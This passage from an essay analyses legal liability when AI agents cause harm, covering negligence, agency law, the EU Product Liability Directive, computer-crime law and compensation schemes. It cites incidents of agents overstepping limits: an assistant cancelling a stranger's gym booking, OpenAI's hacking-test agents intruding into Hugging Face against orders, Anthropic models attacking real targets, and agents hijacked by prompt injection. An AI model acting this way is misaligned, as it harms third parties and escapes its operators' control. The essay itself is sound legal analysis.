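In the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo said plaintiffs will usually have to prove negligence, because courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see the technology as socially useful. Negligence is difficult to prove because nobody has settled what counts as reasonable testing and monitoring. Anat Lior of Drexel University was more optimistic in the same article. She argued that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the software. The gym case fits her argument fairly well, since a properly working assistant should not cancel a stranger's reservation. But a court would still have to determine which of the companies involved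 was at fault.

The stranger would have difficulty claiming damages in negligence, because common-law courts are reluctant to award them for purely financial losses, and losing a place on a waiting list is barely a financial loss. The booking company could have a more substantial claim if it spent money investigating, although its own flaw would reduce what it could recover.

### What the user authorised

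Agency law deals with people who act on behalf of others. A principal is liable for what he authorised, and an employer is usually also liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, including some the employer has forbidden. No court has to treat a program as an employee, and the Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool weighs against doing so. But courts that lack precedents on AI agents are likely to borrow from these rules.

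If courts treat AI agents like employees, the agent's aim could strongly affect whether its operator is liable. American courts generally treat an employee's act as outside the job if it was part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve the employer at all. An agent that removes a stranger from a class to get its user in is serving that user, even if it does so badly, while an agent that an outsider has hijacked through prompt injection is serving the outsider. An agent that cancels a reservation only to see whether it can falls somewhere in between. A finding that the agent acted deliberately would therefore make its operator more likely to be liable if the agent was pursuing the operator's task, and less likely if it had abandoned that task.

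A company that runs agents all day is more like an employer than Bird is. Someone who asks for help with one errand is more like a customer hiring a contractor, and customers are not usually liable for a contractor's wrongs.

A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards by knowingly keeping the benefit. Bird's request to undo the removal is evidence that he did not adopt it. He could also have told the gym, but it is not known whether he did. If he kept the classes that the agent had booked too early, knowing how the agent had got them, he would have adopted those bookings.

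The gym also has the simplest claim, breach of contract. If its terms forbid members to interfere with other bookings, it may be able to cancel Bird's membership without proving that he intended or foresaw anything. Smith similarly noted that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service. In Australia, according to Morrissey, Mellifont and Maxwell, suppliers often try to put the risk of an AI product on its user through their standard terms, and nobody has yet tested whether courts will enforce them. Such a term could stop Bird from recovering his losses from a supplier, but it would not bind the displaced gym member, who never agreed to it.

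### Defective products

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, and generally does not require proof that its maker was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Axios expects the directive to make compensation easier to get, partly because courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

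Under this approach, there is almost no distinction between a bad choice and a fault. If an agent injures somebody because it decided that finishing its task justified the injury, a court can treat the tendency to decide that way as the defect. Proving that the software ran exactly as written does not help the developer. An instruction from the user to cause the harm would matter more, because the developer could then argue that the user caused it, although people may be entitled to expect an agent to refuse.

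The gym case would fail even in Europe, because the directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data they do not use professionally. A lost place in a queue is none of these. Companies cannot claim under the directive, so it offers little help when one firm's agent harms another firm. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might protect whoever supplied OpenClaw but not a company selling access to the model that ran on it.

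The booking software may have been the more obviously defective product, because a system that lets any customer cancel any reservation is unsafe whether the customer is a person, a well-behaved agent or a reckless one. Under the directive, a developer cannot reduce what it owes an injured person just because someone else's conduct contributed to the harm, but it may later be able to recover part of the money from the other company.

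### After the Hugging Face intrusion

In the gym case, a court could treat the user as the person accessing the system. OpenAI has no such user to point to, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning protects it much less than it protected Perplexity. If a program is only a tool, OpenAI is the natural candidate for the person using it.

The CFAA would still require proof that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers intentionally. OpenAI had told its agents to stay on their own targets and did not know where they had gone. Many of the agents intended the intrusion, but a prosecutor could use that only if the law attributed their intention to the company. Otherwise, unless somebody at OpenAI knew enough to be responsible, nobody may have committed a crime, even though the same attack would be a crime if a human employee had planned it.

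A negligence claim would not have that problem. Hugging Face could point to the warnings OpenAI received in May, June and July, and to the cost of rebuilding its own systems. OpenAI could answer that the earlier trouble was inside its own network and did not make an attack on an outsider foreseeable. If Californian law applied, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from relying on the agents' autonomy to avoid liability. Hugging Face could even argue for strict liability under existing law, because American courts sometimes apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Running thousands of persistent agents on hacking tasks with some safeguards switched off is a better candidate than selling an office assistant, and Calo's point about socially useful products applies less strongly to it. A court might still reject strict liability because such tests protect the public, or because proper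 isolation would have made this one safe.

The main official response has come from more than a dozen state attorneys general, who asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Axios interpreted the request as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. Staff messages among those documents could help settle whether OpenAI was reckless.

The victims of Anthropic's models could sue several parties, including Irregular, which built the exercises, and Anthropic, which ran its models in them. Whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed that its targets were simulated would barely affect a negligence claim, because the companies would be equally careless either way for leaving the exercise connected and unmonitored. The finding on the model's reasoning does help determine whether sealing the exercise better would be a sufficient fix.

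### Should the law look for intention in a machine?

Legal scholars disagree about what to do when a claim requires intent and only the AI agent seems to have had any. Daniel Gervais and John Nay treat intent as a legal function that courts can attribute to the people behind an agent. Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, and in *Quoine v B2C2* they attributed a programmer's knowledge to his firm. If a company would be liable for fraud when its salesman lies to a customer, it should also be liable when it replaces him with a program that writes the same lie for the same reason.

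Imputing an agent's intention to a company can misrepresent the company. OpenAI forbade the attack on Hugging Face and gained nothing from it. Calling OpenAI an intentional attacker would obscure its actual wrongdoing, which was letting the tests go on. Imputation is much more convincing when the operator wanted the agent's result, kept the profit, or continued after learning of the method.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume the opposite, that AI agents have no intentions, and would judge them by objective standards. A court would ask how a reasonable person in the agent's place would have behaved, or treat the agent as intending what its conduct would ordinarily imply. This is much more practical, because nobody has to decide whether a chain of thought is sincere. It also stops a company from lowering its duty of care by replacing a person with a program. But conduct alone can mislead, as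 it would with the rival bus company's agent, whose requests looked like everyone else's.

Others would not require a finding of fault. The best argument for strict liability is that operators and developers choose where to send agents, hold the records and can insure against the results, while a stranger harmed by an agent can do none of this. Lior thinks leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. A no-fault fund would go further and pay victims from a levy on the industry, which is attractive when a victim cannot find out whose agent caused the loss.

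The differences become clearer when two companies' agents harm each other. Suppose Ines and Karl use rival booking services whose agents come from different developers. To free places, Ines's agent cancels bookings made by Karl's service, which loses $9,000. Karl's agent floods the class website because of a wrong setting, and Ines's service loses $3,000 in sales. For simplicity, assume financial losses are recoverable.

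| Approach | Ines's service pays | Karl's service pays | What somebody has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputed intention alone | $9,000, perhaps with punitive damages | Nothing | What each agent aimed at, and why its operator should answer for that |
| Objective standards, if a careful operator would have caught the setting | $9,000 | $3,000 | What reasonable conduct required |
| Objective standards, if no careful operator would have caught it | $9,000 | Nothing | The same |
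| Strict liability for operators | $9,000 | $3,000 | Which agent caused which loss |
| No-fault fund | Its levy | Its levy | That agents caused the $12,000 in losses |

Each service may then seek the money from its own developer, and the developers may blame the class website for not limiting requests. Imputed intention covers only half of the dispute, so Ines's service would need another claim for its $3,000. Objective standards can cover all of it, but a court would have to decide what a careful operator would have done in an industry with few settled practices.

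Strict liability looks simple in the table because each loss has one cause. Suppose instead that each agent retried faster whenever the other did, until the website failed and the services lost the same amounts as in the table. Each agent helped to cause both losses. If each operator has to compensate the other in full, Ines's service pays $9,000 and Karl's pays $3,000, so the two exchange losses. A court could divide the total by fault, but it would then have to ask again who was careless. If neither operator was, each service bears its own loss.

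A fund works best for that kind of emergent harm because it does not need to identify a culprit. It works worst for the cancelled bookings, because if both services pay the same levy, Ines's service loses almost nothing when its agent takes places from a competitor. The fund could charge more to operators with bad records, but it would then have to investigate which records were bad, and operators would have a reason to dispute the findings.

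Objective standards seem the best general rule for compensation, with strict liability for unusually dangerous tests and perhaps a fund for victims who cannot trace the agent responsible. But fines meant to condemn, and certainly prison, should depend on what a person intended, knew or consciously risked. An agent's deliberate plan can be evidence of that, especially if its operator had seen similar plans before, but it cannot replace proof of the person's own state of mind.
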